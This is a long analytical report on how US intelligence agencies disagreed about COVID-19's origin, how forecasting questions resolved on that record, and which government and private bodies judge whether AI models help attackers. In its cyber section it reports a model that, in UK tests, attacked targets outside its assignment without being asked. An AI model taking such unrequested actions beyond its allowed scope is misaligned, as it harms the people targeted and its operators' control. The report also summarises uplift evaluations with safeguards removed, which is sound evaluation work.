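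The dissenters were right about the tubes. After the 2003 invasion, US inspectors in the Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for them and that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. But the Energy Department was wrong about the programme, because it had accepted on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding it. The State Department's bureau had found no compelling case for that.

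It would have been difficult to tell in advance which agencies were right by looking for the relevant experts. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center specialised in conventional weapons, yet it had wrongly advised that the tubes were a poor fit for rockets. Agreement among the agencies was no more reliable than a majority view, since none formally dissented from the mistaken judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

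The public had little chance of spotting the better argument. In its unclassified white paper of October 2002, the government wrote that most intelligence specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and some disagreed, but it did not mention that the Energy Department was among the dissenters. Anyone trying to weigh the COVID-19 tally faces the same difficulty because ODNI left agencies unnamed.

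### Russia in 2016

The agencies can also agree on an answer and differ only in confidence. In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency published a joint assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. All three judged that Vladimir Putin and his government had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

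A tally would show all three agencies in agreement, yet this judgment became the most disputed part of the document, and congressional committees also split over it. Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee said in 2018 that the analysis of Putin's intentions had not met professional standards. In 2020, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in a bipartisan report that the assessment was sound and the difference in confidence was reasonable.

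In July 2025, after Trump took office again, the CIA released a memo that criticised the work behind the judgment but did not directly contradict any earlier intelligence (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). A critic can thus weaken confidence in a judgment without showing that it is false.

### "Havana syndrome"

The closest parallel to the COVID-19 assessments is the investigation into the headaches, dizziness and strange sounds that US officials began reporting in Cuba in 2016. The government calls these "anomalous health incidents". As with COVID-19, investigators had to explain past events from incomplete records, and a foreign government might have been responsible.

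In March 2023, five of seven agencies thought it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible for the reported incidents, with moderate or higher confidence. The other two thought it unlikely, with low confidence. By the time ODNI published an update in January 2025, two agencies had changed their views, and both held their new views with low confidence. One saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon or prototype to harm a small number of the people who had reported symptoms. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a device, but still thought it unlikely that anybody had used it in the reported incidents.

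Both agencies had changed their minds about a foreign weapon, but only one had changed its mind about whether an attack might have happened. A headline could have accurately reported the first fact and hidden that difference. Readers of the assessments could see it because the agencies used the standard likelihood terms, which they had not done in their statements on COVID-19's origin. Even the agency that moved furthest had not concluded that a weapon was the probable cause.

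Five of the seven agencies kept their earlier judgment and the other two changed theirs, as a minority did on COVID-19. No public evidence has established which group is right.

### Withdrawn assessments and dismissed officials

Agencies can also change the record long after publication. On 20 February 2026, John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 CIA products from the previous decade. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them from hundreds it reviewed, and an internal review under the CIA's deputy director agreed. According to CIA (2026), the products fell short of professional standards and were not independent of political considerations.

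The CIA published redacted versions of three of the products. They date from 2015, 2020 and 2021 and cover LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic, and women's role in white violent extremism. None is about COVID-19's origin. The CIA did not name the other 16 or say how many of the 19 it had withdrawn outright.

Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision. Lyngaas quotes him as saying that he had sent such reports back to the agency for years because they "contain no intelligence". A product can deserve that criticism whoever is in power. But presidents appoint the board's members, and the CIA judged the three published products against "the President's expectations" of an independent workforce, which is a questionable way to test independence from the President. In its statement,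 the CIA criticises bias and poor rigour but does not identify a false conclusion in any of the 19.

The people who write assessments can also be replaced. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard dismissed Michael Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, about a week after a records request made a Council memo on Venezuela public. In March, President Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, on the grounds that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. In the memo, dated 7 April, the Council judged that the government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly dissented because they thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

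ODNI said Gabbard was ending the politicisation of intelligence, and officials said whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence to justify the dismissals, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the President. The New York Times then reported emails in which Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, asked for the analysis to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against her or Trump. Kent's defenders said he wanted to add missing context.

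The government has not said that the memo was the reason for the dismissals, and the timing does not prove it. Analysts could still infer a connection. Because the COVID-19 tally counts the Council's assessment separately, a change in the Council's leadership could affect both the next joint document and the next count.

### Why these cases give no base rate

These cases show that each kind of failure is possible, but they don't show how often agencies divide, how often dissenters are right or how often a published judgment survives, which someone predicting an official body's behavior would want to know. In 2002 a majority of agencies was wrong about Iraq's aluminum tubes, and the agencies were wrong about its chemical and biological weapons without any formal dissent. Two agencies changed their judgments on Havana syndrome in under two years, while the CIA acted against one of its products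 11 years after publishing it.

But these cases are well known because they went wrong or became controversial, so they cannot be used to estimate the frequencies. Estimates that every agency agreed on and that proved correct seldom make the news and may still be secret. The cases also cannot show how often dissenters are right, because later evidence has clearly shown who was right in only one of the three earlier US disputes. That was the dispute over Iraq, where an invasion gave inspectors access to the country.

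The CIA's review doesn't provide an error rate, though it looks more promising because it started from a large group of products. The board was looking for political bias, and nobody has said how it chose which products to read. The CIA said only that there were "hundreds". If the board read 300, it objected to about 6 percent of them, and if it read 900, about 2 percent.

A usable base rate would require a random sample of joint assessments, including secret ones, that records each agency's original position, any later changes and, where known, the truth. Until someone with access to the archive compiles that sample, any estimate of how often a split like the one over COVID-19 will recur should be a wide range.

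## What happened to forecasting questions that relied on these agencies?

When ODNI published its August 2021 summary, two public forecasting websites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, had open questions about whether officials would endorse a laboratory origin. Good Judgment Open later resolved its question as "no", while Metaculus resolved its question as "ambiguous". Both could read the same summary, so the difference probably came from how they had worded their questions.

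### Would any federal body "conclude" it?

Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) was about a possible origin in a laboratory in Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan, and had a deadline of June 2022. It opened on 20 May 2021 and drew 205 forecasters, whose combined forecast was 37 percent, with a range of 25 to 45 percent. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous on 8 December 2021, almost six months before the deadline.

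The website's summary of the question includes neither the full criteria nor a reason for the ruling, so any explanation is a guess. The most likely cause is the August 2021 assessment, in which one unnamed agency favoured a laboratory-associated incident with moderate confidence. That agency was a federal body, but it had said only which origin it thought most likely, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a conclusion.

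Location is a second difficulty, because the agency's scenario included sampling by the Wuhan Institute of Virology. If a researcher from the Institute had caught the virus in a cave in Yunnan, the agency would have been right, but the virus would not have originated in a laboratory in Hubei.

Forecasters also had less to predict than the question's wording suggests. On 27 May 2021, a week after the question opened, ODNI announced that one agency already leaned towards a laboratory accident. After that, forecasters mostly had to guess whether that agency would become more confident in its view and whether Metaculus would count the result.

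The 37 percent figure combines these two guesses. Suppose one forecaster is certain that an agency will publish a moderate-confidence judgment but sees a 37 percent chance that Metaculus will count it. Another sees a 50 percent chance of publication and a 74 percent chance that Metaculus will count the judgment if it is published. Both enter 37 percent, although they disagree about what the agencies will do. Because the question closed without an answer, a forecaster who had foreseen the August judgment got no credit for it.

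### A joint statement or a majority

Good Judgment Open asked a narrower question: whether the US Intelligence Community would publicly state before 1 January 2022 that a laboratory accident was more probable than natural infection from animals. The question drew 761 forecasts from 294 forecasters and closed as no.

Two features made the question easier to settle. "More probable" is a comparison, and the agencies were already writing in comparisons, so nobody had to decide how much certainty a "conclusion" needs. The background text referred forecasters to Directive 203 for the agencies' terms. The question also concerned the view of the intelligence community as a whole, so a single agency's view could appear in a joint document, as it did in August, without counting as the community's view.

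Metaculus' *By 2025, will a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations support* (2021) also used a comparative test, requiring a majority to support a laboratory leak over a natural origin. It opened on 22 November 2021, when only one of the nine bodies favoured a laboratory. Its 354 forecasters put the chance at 1 percent, and Metaculus gives a range of 0.1 to 3 percent. The answer on 1 January 2025 was no.

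The forecasters were right, but the question measured very little of what happened while it was open. In those three years, the Energy Department came to favor a laboratory origin and, if James Erdman's dates are correct, so did the CIA. Neither change brought the count near a majority. A forecaster who foresaw both changes could have entered the same 1 percent, and earned the same score, as one who expected none.

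The background text of an older Metaculus question needed a correction. A user called Tamay wrote the question early in the pandemic, when two Chinese scientists had claimed in a preprint that the virus probably came from a Wuhan laboratory. The text cited Trevor Bedford, a scientist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, as disputing a laboratory origin because he saw no evidence of genetic engineering. A July 2021 note clarified that his remark was evidence only against scenarios involving genetic modification. Forecasters who relied on the earlier text might have thought the whole laboratory hypothesis was weaker than his remark implied.

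### "Definitively" on Polymarket

Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, exchanged about $914,000 in a 2024 market on the virus's origin. The market would resolve to yes only if an official stated the origin "definitively". How Polymarket settled the market and whether it opened a successor in 2025 are unconfirmed.

No intelligence agency is known to have made such a statement in 2024. The closest statement from elsewhere in government was the House subcommittee's December press release, in which the majority said it had "confirmed the most likely origin". Traders could have disputed whether that phrase qualified, since "confirmed" sounds more definitive than "most likely". The dispute would have mattered only if the rule covered members of Congress.

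Intelligence analysts can hardly ever satisfy the word "definitively", though it looks like a safeguard against weak evidence. The highest term on Directive 203's list is "almost certain", which stops at 99 percent, so analysts who follow the directive leave some room for doubt even when their evidence is excellent. Press secretaries and political appointees don't have to follow it. In late January 2025, a few weeks after the end of the year the market covered, the White House press secretary called a laboratory leak "the confirmable truth".

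If the market had run for another year, her remark would have been a strong argument for resolving it yes, although the CIA had just reported low confidence and most of the nine bodies still favoured a natural origin. A trader could have predicted the result better by studying the election than by studying the virus, because the strict adverb in the question meant that only a careless official would make a statement that counted.

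### Questions that did without an official answer

Some organisers avoided relying on the agencies altogether. In 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative used a pair of questions. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *[Experimental] Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* (2021), participants gave their own beliefs and received no score. In the second question, the organisers scored participants' predictions of what the crowd's answer to the first would be on 1 October.

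The method, called reciprocal scoring, is meant for questions whose answer may never be known. On 1 October the crowd put a laboratory origin at 35.23 percent. A participant who had predicted 40 percent on the sister question would therefore score better than one who had predicted 10 percent, whether or not the virus came from a laboratory. To do well, participants had to guess what new information would appear by October and how other people would react to it.

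This gives people a reason to think carefully and a date on which they will learn their score. But it rewards them for predicting the crowd's mistakes as much as its insights. Participants could also cheat by answering the first question dishonestly to pull the consensus towards their prediction on the second. The organisers admitted this in the question's text and asked people not to do it. That might work when the reward is a place on a leaderboard, but would be much riskier with $914,000 at stake.

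Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, leaves the resolution of *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* to the person who wrote the question. The question stays open until its author has looked at all the notable evidence, is more than 98 percent confident of an answer and expects no more relevant evidence soon. The author promises to consult other users before resolving it and not to bet. Evidence as strong as that for human-caused climate change would be enough, the author says. If the evidence never gets that strong, the question stays open indefinitely.

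In 2026 the market stood at 25 percent, after traders had exchanged about 4.7 million units of play money. That price is an imperfect estimate of where the virus came from, because traders who doubt that the author will ever reach 98 percent confidence have little to gain from correcting it, even if they think it is wrong. Manifold reduces this problem by lending people their stake back after a few months. When commenters complained that the market would never resolve, one user recommended another that settles at regular intervals and relies on many people's editorial judgment instead of one person's opinion.

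The price has moved on arguments as well as new facts. Manifold's chart shows it falling 13 percentage points when the Rootclaim debate came out and another 12 when Astral Codex Ten reviewed the debate. The review mostly summarized what was said there, so either it reached traders who had missed the original or some traders counted the same evidence twice.

RAND and Manifold also defined a laboratory origin more narrowly than the agencies did. Both would count a natural virus that escaped from a laboratory after researchers had collected it, but not an infection that a researcher caught from an animal in the field, which the agencies class as a laboratory-associated incident. RAND's organisers added this clarification a day after their question opened. So a forecaster who fully agreed with the CIA's judgment could still give a lower probability on either website.

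Questions whose titles name no official body can also end without an answer. Metaculus' *Will it turn out that Covid-19 originated inside a research lab* drew 877 forecasters and resolved as Ambiguous. The median forecast was 6 percent and the mean 12.4 percent, so a minority must have given much higher odds than the rest.

In January 2025 Metaculus tried basing a question on a market price. *Will the Manifold market "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?" be higher* (2025) was about whether that market would spend most of the last week of the year above 68 percent or below 28 percent. The 847 forecasters put the chance at 30 percent. This should have been the easiest question of all to settle, because anyone can look up the price, but Metaculus annulled it. Its summary does not show why.

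Another option is to ask forecasters for their beliefs and never resolve the question. Good Judgment (2024) did this for a client with its Superforecasters, people it selects for their record of accurate predictions. In December 2023 the client sent feedback, with readings on both sides and questions about particular studies, and in the following days the Superforecasters lowered their confidence in a natural origin. They may have learned something from the readings, but with no outcome to score them against, nobody can check whether the client's feedback made the forecast more accurate or only moved it towards what the client found interesting.

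A report on forecasters' views of the laboratory hypothesis could thus cite 6, 25, 35 or 37 percent. The last two figures are nearly equal, but RAND's crowd was estimating the probability that the virus came from a laboratory, while Metaculus' crowd was estimating the probability that a federal body would conclude that it did.

### The same record under ten rules

The table applies ten possible resolution rules to the positions described earlier. "Support" means a body considers a laboratory-associated incident the more likely origin. The January 2025 column covers positions through the end of that month. The last column is based on the assumption that the positions in the January 2025 memo still hold, because the agencies have published no later joint assessment.

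| Who must support a laboratory origin? | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agency, at any confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any agency, at moderate confidence or higher | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| At least two agencies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At least three agencies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The CIA | No | No | Yes | Yes |
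| The National Intelligence Council | No | No | No | No |
| A majority of the nine bodies | No (1) | No (2) | No (3) | No (3) |
| A majority of all 18 agencies | No (1) | No (2) | No (3) | No (3) |
| All nine bodies | No | No | No | No |
| The White House, in a public statement | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If "probably" counts as yes, two of the ten rules give a yes in August 2021, three in June 2023 and six in January 2025. That month, two organisers could have applied their rules correctly and still announced opposite answers on whether US intelligence supported a laboratory origin.

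### The verb

The table uses "supports", the least demanding verb. An agency supports one explanation over another if it thinks the first is even slightly more likely, so the CIA's January 2025 statement counts despite the agency's low confidence.

If the rules required agencies to "conclude" that the virus came from a laboratory, any agency assessment favouring that origin would be open to dispute, because journalists use the word loosely. An NBC News report quoted in ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025) said the CIA "has concluded that it's likely" that the virus leaked from a laboratory, and mentioned the agency's low confidence in the same sentence. Fortune also wrote of the CIA's low confidence "in its own conclusion". An organiser who followed that usage would resolve the question as yes, but one who thinks a conclusion ends an inquiry would resolve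 it as no, and could cite Çebi Demir, who wrote in June 2026 that the agencies had reached no definitive conclusion.

If the question included the word "definitively", the first nine rows would become no on every date, and only the White House would still produce a yes. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", which leaves no room for a second explanation.

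A question about whether the CIA would *change* its assessment would have caused another argument. According to U.S. Right to Know, the Council's memo describes the CIA as having decided "to more precisely define its position". That could mean the CIA changed its mind, or that it had been leaning one way for some time and finally said so. Most readers of the tally would count a move from undecided to a laboratory origin as a change, but a losing trader could use the memo's wording to dispute that.

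### The count and the denominator

Many of the answers in the table depend only on how many bodies must agree. A threshold of one was met before the August 2021 summary came out, two was met in 2023, and three was met when the CIA announced its choice. Five has never been met. In 2021, a question writer may have thought the difference between "two" and "three" was unimportant, but it would have reversed the answer in June 2023.

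The result also depends on whether a majority means five of the nine bodies that have taken part in the tally or ten of the 18 members of the intelligence community. One of the nine, the Council, belongs to ODNI, which is itself one of the 18. Even if all nine had endorsed a laboratory origin, they would have made up exactly half of the intelligence community, so a rule that required a majority of all 18 could not have produced a yes from any of the three joint documents, whatever the evidence.

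Official statements and news reports made this easy to overlook. In May 2021 the Washington Examiner's *Spy office confirms at least one intelligence agency is leaning toward COVID* reported that one of 18 agencies leaned towards a laboratory origin, two towards a natural one, and the vast majority were undecided. Three months later, the summary covered only half of the community and listed three undecided agencies. A reader comparing the two counts might wrongly conclude that about a dozen agencies had made up their minds over the summer.

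Organisers could also leave out the undecided bodies. By January 2025, four agencies favoured a natural origin and three a laboratory origin, not counting the Council. If one agency had switched from natural to laboratory, a laboratory origin would have had the support of a majority of the agencies with a view, but only four of the nine bodies overall. Metaculus' phrase "a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations" leaves unclear which denominator applies. This ambiguity caused no problem because the answer was the same under all of them.

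### The confidence floor

A resolution rule can ignore judgments below a certain level of confidence. In August 2021, this would have made no difference to a question about whether any agency favored a laboratory origin, because the FBI did so with moderate confidence. It would have made a large difference to later questions about whether two or three agencies did, since the Energy Department and the CIA both reportedly had low confidence. Going by publicly known positions, no more than one agency has ever supported a laboratory origin with moderate confidence.

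Setting a minimum confidence level can also reverse the result it was meant to make more reliable. In August 2021, all five bodies that favoured a natural origin had low confidence. An organiser who counted only judgments with moderate confidence or higher would have counted one for the laboratory hypothesis and none for a natural origin.

The floor works only if the authority publishes confidence levels, and ODNI left them out of its June 2023 report. An organiser that month could have assumed the FBI's 2021 level still applied, or waited for an official statement. The table uses "probably" for this reason. The assumption looks sound for January 2025, because Hart reports that the FBI's confidence is still moderate. But a question that accepted only ODNI's published reports as evidence would have had a clear answer in 2021 and none in June 2023.

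### The date that counts

Organisers must also decide whether an agency has to reach its judgment before the deadline or publish it by then. The public learned of the CIA's judgment on 25 January 2025, but Erdman says the agency reached it in November 2024. A question asking whether the CIA would support a laboratory origin by 31 December 2024 would have resolved as no on the evidence available at the deadline, and perhaps as yes if the organiser looked again after Erdman's testimony.

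There was a similar problem with the FBI. Its judgment became public in August 2021, but the agency was not named as the source until February 2023. A question about "any agency" could be answered in 2021, but one about the FBI would have stayed open for another year and a half, or expired as no, even though the FBI's view had not changed.

Finer details take longer to become public. Two unnamed agencies changed their confidence levels, but this stayed secret until ODNI released the January 2025 memo in June 2026. If one of them had moved from low to moderate confidence in a laboratory origin, a question requiring two agencies at that level should have resolved as yes in January 2025. Nobody outside government can tell whether such a question would have had the wrong answer for almost two years.

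### Choosing who speaks

The Council and the White House give opposite answers in the last two columns. Both are official sources, so a loosely worded question about what "the US government" believes could have relied on either.

Naming a single office does not always solve this. If a question had named only ODNI as its authority, a forecaster could have found support for either answer in the same week of June 2026. The Council's memo supported one answer, and an ODNI web page that referred to "the virus' lab-leak origins" supported the other.

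## Which bodies would judge AI uplift, and have they already disagreed?

By the end of November 2026, no public record showed two government bodies giving opposite answers about whether the same AI model helps attackers. Governments, researchers and AI developers have published findings that seem to conflict, mostly because they tested different people, models or tasks. The lack of official disagreement is weak evidence that government bodies agree, because the main US testing centre stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026.

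### US government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the most obvious US candidate to judge AI uplift. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI.

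AI companies let the centre test their models under voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often weakened or removed a model's safeguards for these tests, so the results could show what an attacker might achieve after bypassing the safeguards. The centre published some of its findings, and NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

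In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre kept testing models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It had not resumed publication by early November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

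The centre still publishes general guidance. In October it joined two security agencies in issuing NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers cases where AI agents do things nobody told them to do. On 24 November it asked for comments by 22 February on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring uplift itself. Officials therefore let the centre advise others on measuring uplift, but not tell the public how much uplift it has found in any particular model.

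The centre also leads a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members as the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce has since added other members. According to the Department of Energy, the taskforce covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

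TRAINS resembles the process behind a joint intelligence assessment because experts from several agencies can take part in one evaluation and comment on it. But it isn't known to have published an assessment of any model, and no public rule requires it to record dissent. If the Energy Department and the NSA disagreed about a model, outsiders would have no tally of agency positions like the one for COVID-19's origin.

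The Energy Department's laboratories could contribute scientific analysis, as Livermore did on COVID-19, but they have no known public role as a separate authority on uplift. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the testing centre into the Energy Department, partly because of the department's national security resources, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The NSA may now be the most authoritative US judge of AI models' cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, created a classified process for identifying "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities exceed a secret threshold. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to such a model before they release it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that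 the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The NSA could therefore decide that a model had crossed the threshold without the public learning of the decision or the threshold.

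### The UK institute and outside experts

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest foreign equivalent of the US centre, and it still publishes results. According to Transformer, it has almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News puts the institute's budget at about eight times the US centre's. The estimates are compatible because Transformer counts part of a temporary loan and puts the US centre's funding for the year at $15 million instead of $10 million.

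The UK institute cannot order a company to change or withhold a model, but it advises regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its findings reach the public through developers' documents. Transformer notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from the US centre. The US centre may have found fewer, or the companies may not have been free to report what it found.

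The National Academies advise the US government through committees of experts. They are better placed to review a field than to judge a new model, because a committee report takes many months, during which developers may release several models. The Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) mainly covered specialised tools trained on biological data. The committee thought these tools could help design simple biological molecules but could not yet design a new virus from scratch.

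RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, works faster but has published differing conclusions. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with AI models and plans that other teams wrote without them. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argued that existing models had already raised the risk. Neither publication is a formal judgment by RAND.

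### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public experiment on novices came from a private group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, a randomised trial that ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

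All participants could search the internet. Half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The team told participants what to achieve but not how.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person could easily be chance, but when so few people succeed, a trial of this size can also miss a real effect. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the completion rate, the trial would have missed it more often than not.

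After seeing these low completion rates, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true figure under the model, ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62. The estimated chance of any improvement was 85.5 percent, which is "very likely" on Directive 203's scale, but that includes improvements too small to matter to an attacker.

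The two analyses differ in direction for the core sequence. The simple count gives a ratio of 0.79, meaning that people with AI did slightly worse, while the statistical model gives 1.32. The model also uses results from the other tasks and partial success within the sequence, where people with AI usually did better. They had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without AI, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

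The first analysis deserves more trust as a test because Hong and colleagues committed to it before the trial. The second uses more of the data, but the team chose it afterwards. An official could accurately cite the first to say that AI gave novices no significant help, or the second to say that it probably gave them modest help.

Some of the novices' difficulty came from using the models badly. They had four hours of training and struggled to get accurate answers on the task that depended most on analysing genetic sequences. A more skilled user might have gained more from the same models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped.

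The trial is also a poor guide to newer models. No comparable randomised trial of novices in a laboratory appears to have tested a model released in 2026, so a body that cited the 2025 result as evidence about a current model would be assuming that a year of development had made little difference.

The UK institute has reported a seemingly much larger effect. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) said that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, compared with using only the internet. Its participants had to write a plan, whereas those in the trial had to carry one out. An example with invented numbers shows how the two findings could both be correct. Suppose that AI raises the share of novices who can write a good plan in a day from 10 to 50 percent, but that most novices can find one online within eight weeks. AI would then give a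 fivefold advantage on the first day and a small one by the end of the eight weeks.

Automated tests measure uplift even less directly. The best models already outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, yet most of the novices who used such models in the trial failed. According to ExecutiveGov, the US centre acknowledges in its draft guidance on benchmarks that they are less suited to evaluations in which a person works with the model.

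### What developers decide about their own models

AI developers test their models against thresholds they set themselves and publish the results in documents called system cards. They know their models best and can test them earliest, but they have a commercial interest in the results.

In July 2025, while the novice trial was under way, OpenAI treated its new product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" in biology. Under its rules at the time, that rating meant a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this and had applied the rating as a precaution.

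The trial is compatible with that decision. OpenAI said it could not safely assume the threshold had not been reached, and the trial's interval is wide enough to include a substantial effect. The trial also tested models from several companies, so it did not isolate the effect of ChatGPT agent.

Precautionary ratings are hard to compare because they combine an estimate of risk with a decision about how much risk to accept. Suppose two developers each estimate a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed the same threshold. One adds safeguards whenever the chance exceeds 10 percent, and the other waits until it exceeds 50 percent. The first would announce that it is treating the model as dangerous, and the second that the threshold has not been reached, even though they agree about the evidence. Developers seldom publish such percentages.

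In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model can save a skilled team time on a known weapon without enabling the team to invent a new one.

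We can't learn much about novices from either statement, or about skilled attackers from the trial. Expert teams already have the practical experience that most of the trial's participants lacked, so AI might remove a different obstacle for them, or give them little help.

### Cyber attacks

Testers can measure cyber capabilities more directly than biological ones. They can place a model in a simulated computer network, called a test range, and count how often it completes an attack, repeating the test many times without recruiting and training people. The UK institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that recent models were improving on its cyber tasks at a faster rate than the earlier trend.

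A later result shows both the strength and the limits of this approach. In September 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release and with the company's cyber filters off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent.

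The increase is large, but it does not measure uplift, because no human attacker took part. The result also mixes what a model can do with what it tends to do, because a model capable of the attack that never attempted it would have scored zero. Under the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, an agent's significant uninstructed action of this kind is a "control incident" when it breaches its operator's limits. Cases where an attacker directs the agent are a separate category.

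A test range can still provide some evidence about uplift. If a model can complete a whole attack alone, someone with no skills might be able to launch one by asking it to, though an experienced team might gain little. To give a figure for either group, a body would have to test both groups or infer their likely success from the range results.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyber capabilities in its framework. On 1 September, 25 days later, it named Astra its first model at that level. This updated OpenAI's position without contradicting it, because the August statement was not a finding and had left the question open.

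The rating also covers capabilities that most customers can't use. OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI could therefore be right that the underlying model is at the Critical level, and a critic could also be right that the released product gives ordinary users little help with an attack. The same caution applies to the novice trial and to Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5, because both concern models without their usual safeguards.

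Government restrictions are an unreliable substitute for a published finding. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The US testing centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations had little influence on what happened. Senior officials then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Officials disagreed about what to do, but this doesn't show that they disagreed about how much the models would help an attacker.

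### Which disagreements are real?

Two bodies contradict each other only if they give different answers about the same model, safeguards, attacker, task and threshold. Few published findings meet that standard.

| Statements that seem to conflict | What differs | Real contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| No significant gain for novices (Hong and colleagues); almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan (UK institute) | Practical work or a written plan | No |
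| No significant gain for novices (Hong and colleagues); "High" in biology (OpenAI, 2025) | A measured result or a precaution | No |
| Significant uplift; threshold not crossed (both Anthropic, 2026) | Help for skilled attackers or novel weapons | No |
| Cannot rule out "Critical"; "Critical" (both OpenAI, 2026) | The date and the strength of the claim | No, an update |
| No significant difference; existing models raise the risk (both RAND publications) | The models, the method and the importance of practical skill | Partly |

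The RAND publications come closest to a real disagreement. Brent and McKelvey examined newer models and also argued that developers' safety assessments had exaggerated how much an attacker needs practical skills that are hard to learn from text. If they are right, an AI model that gives good written guidance removes much of the barrier. Otherwise, a novice with excellent instructions may still fail.

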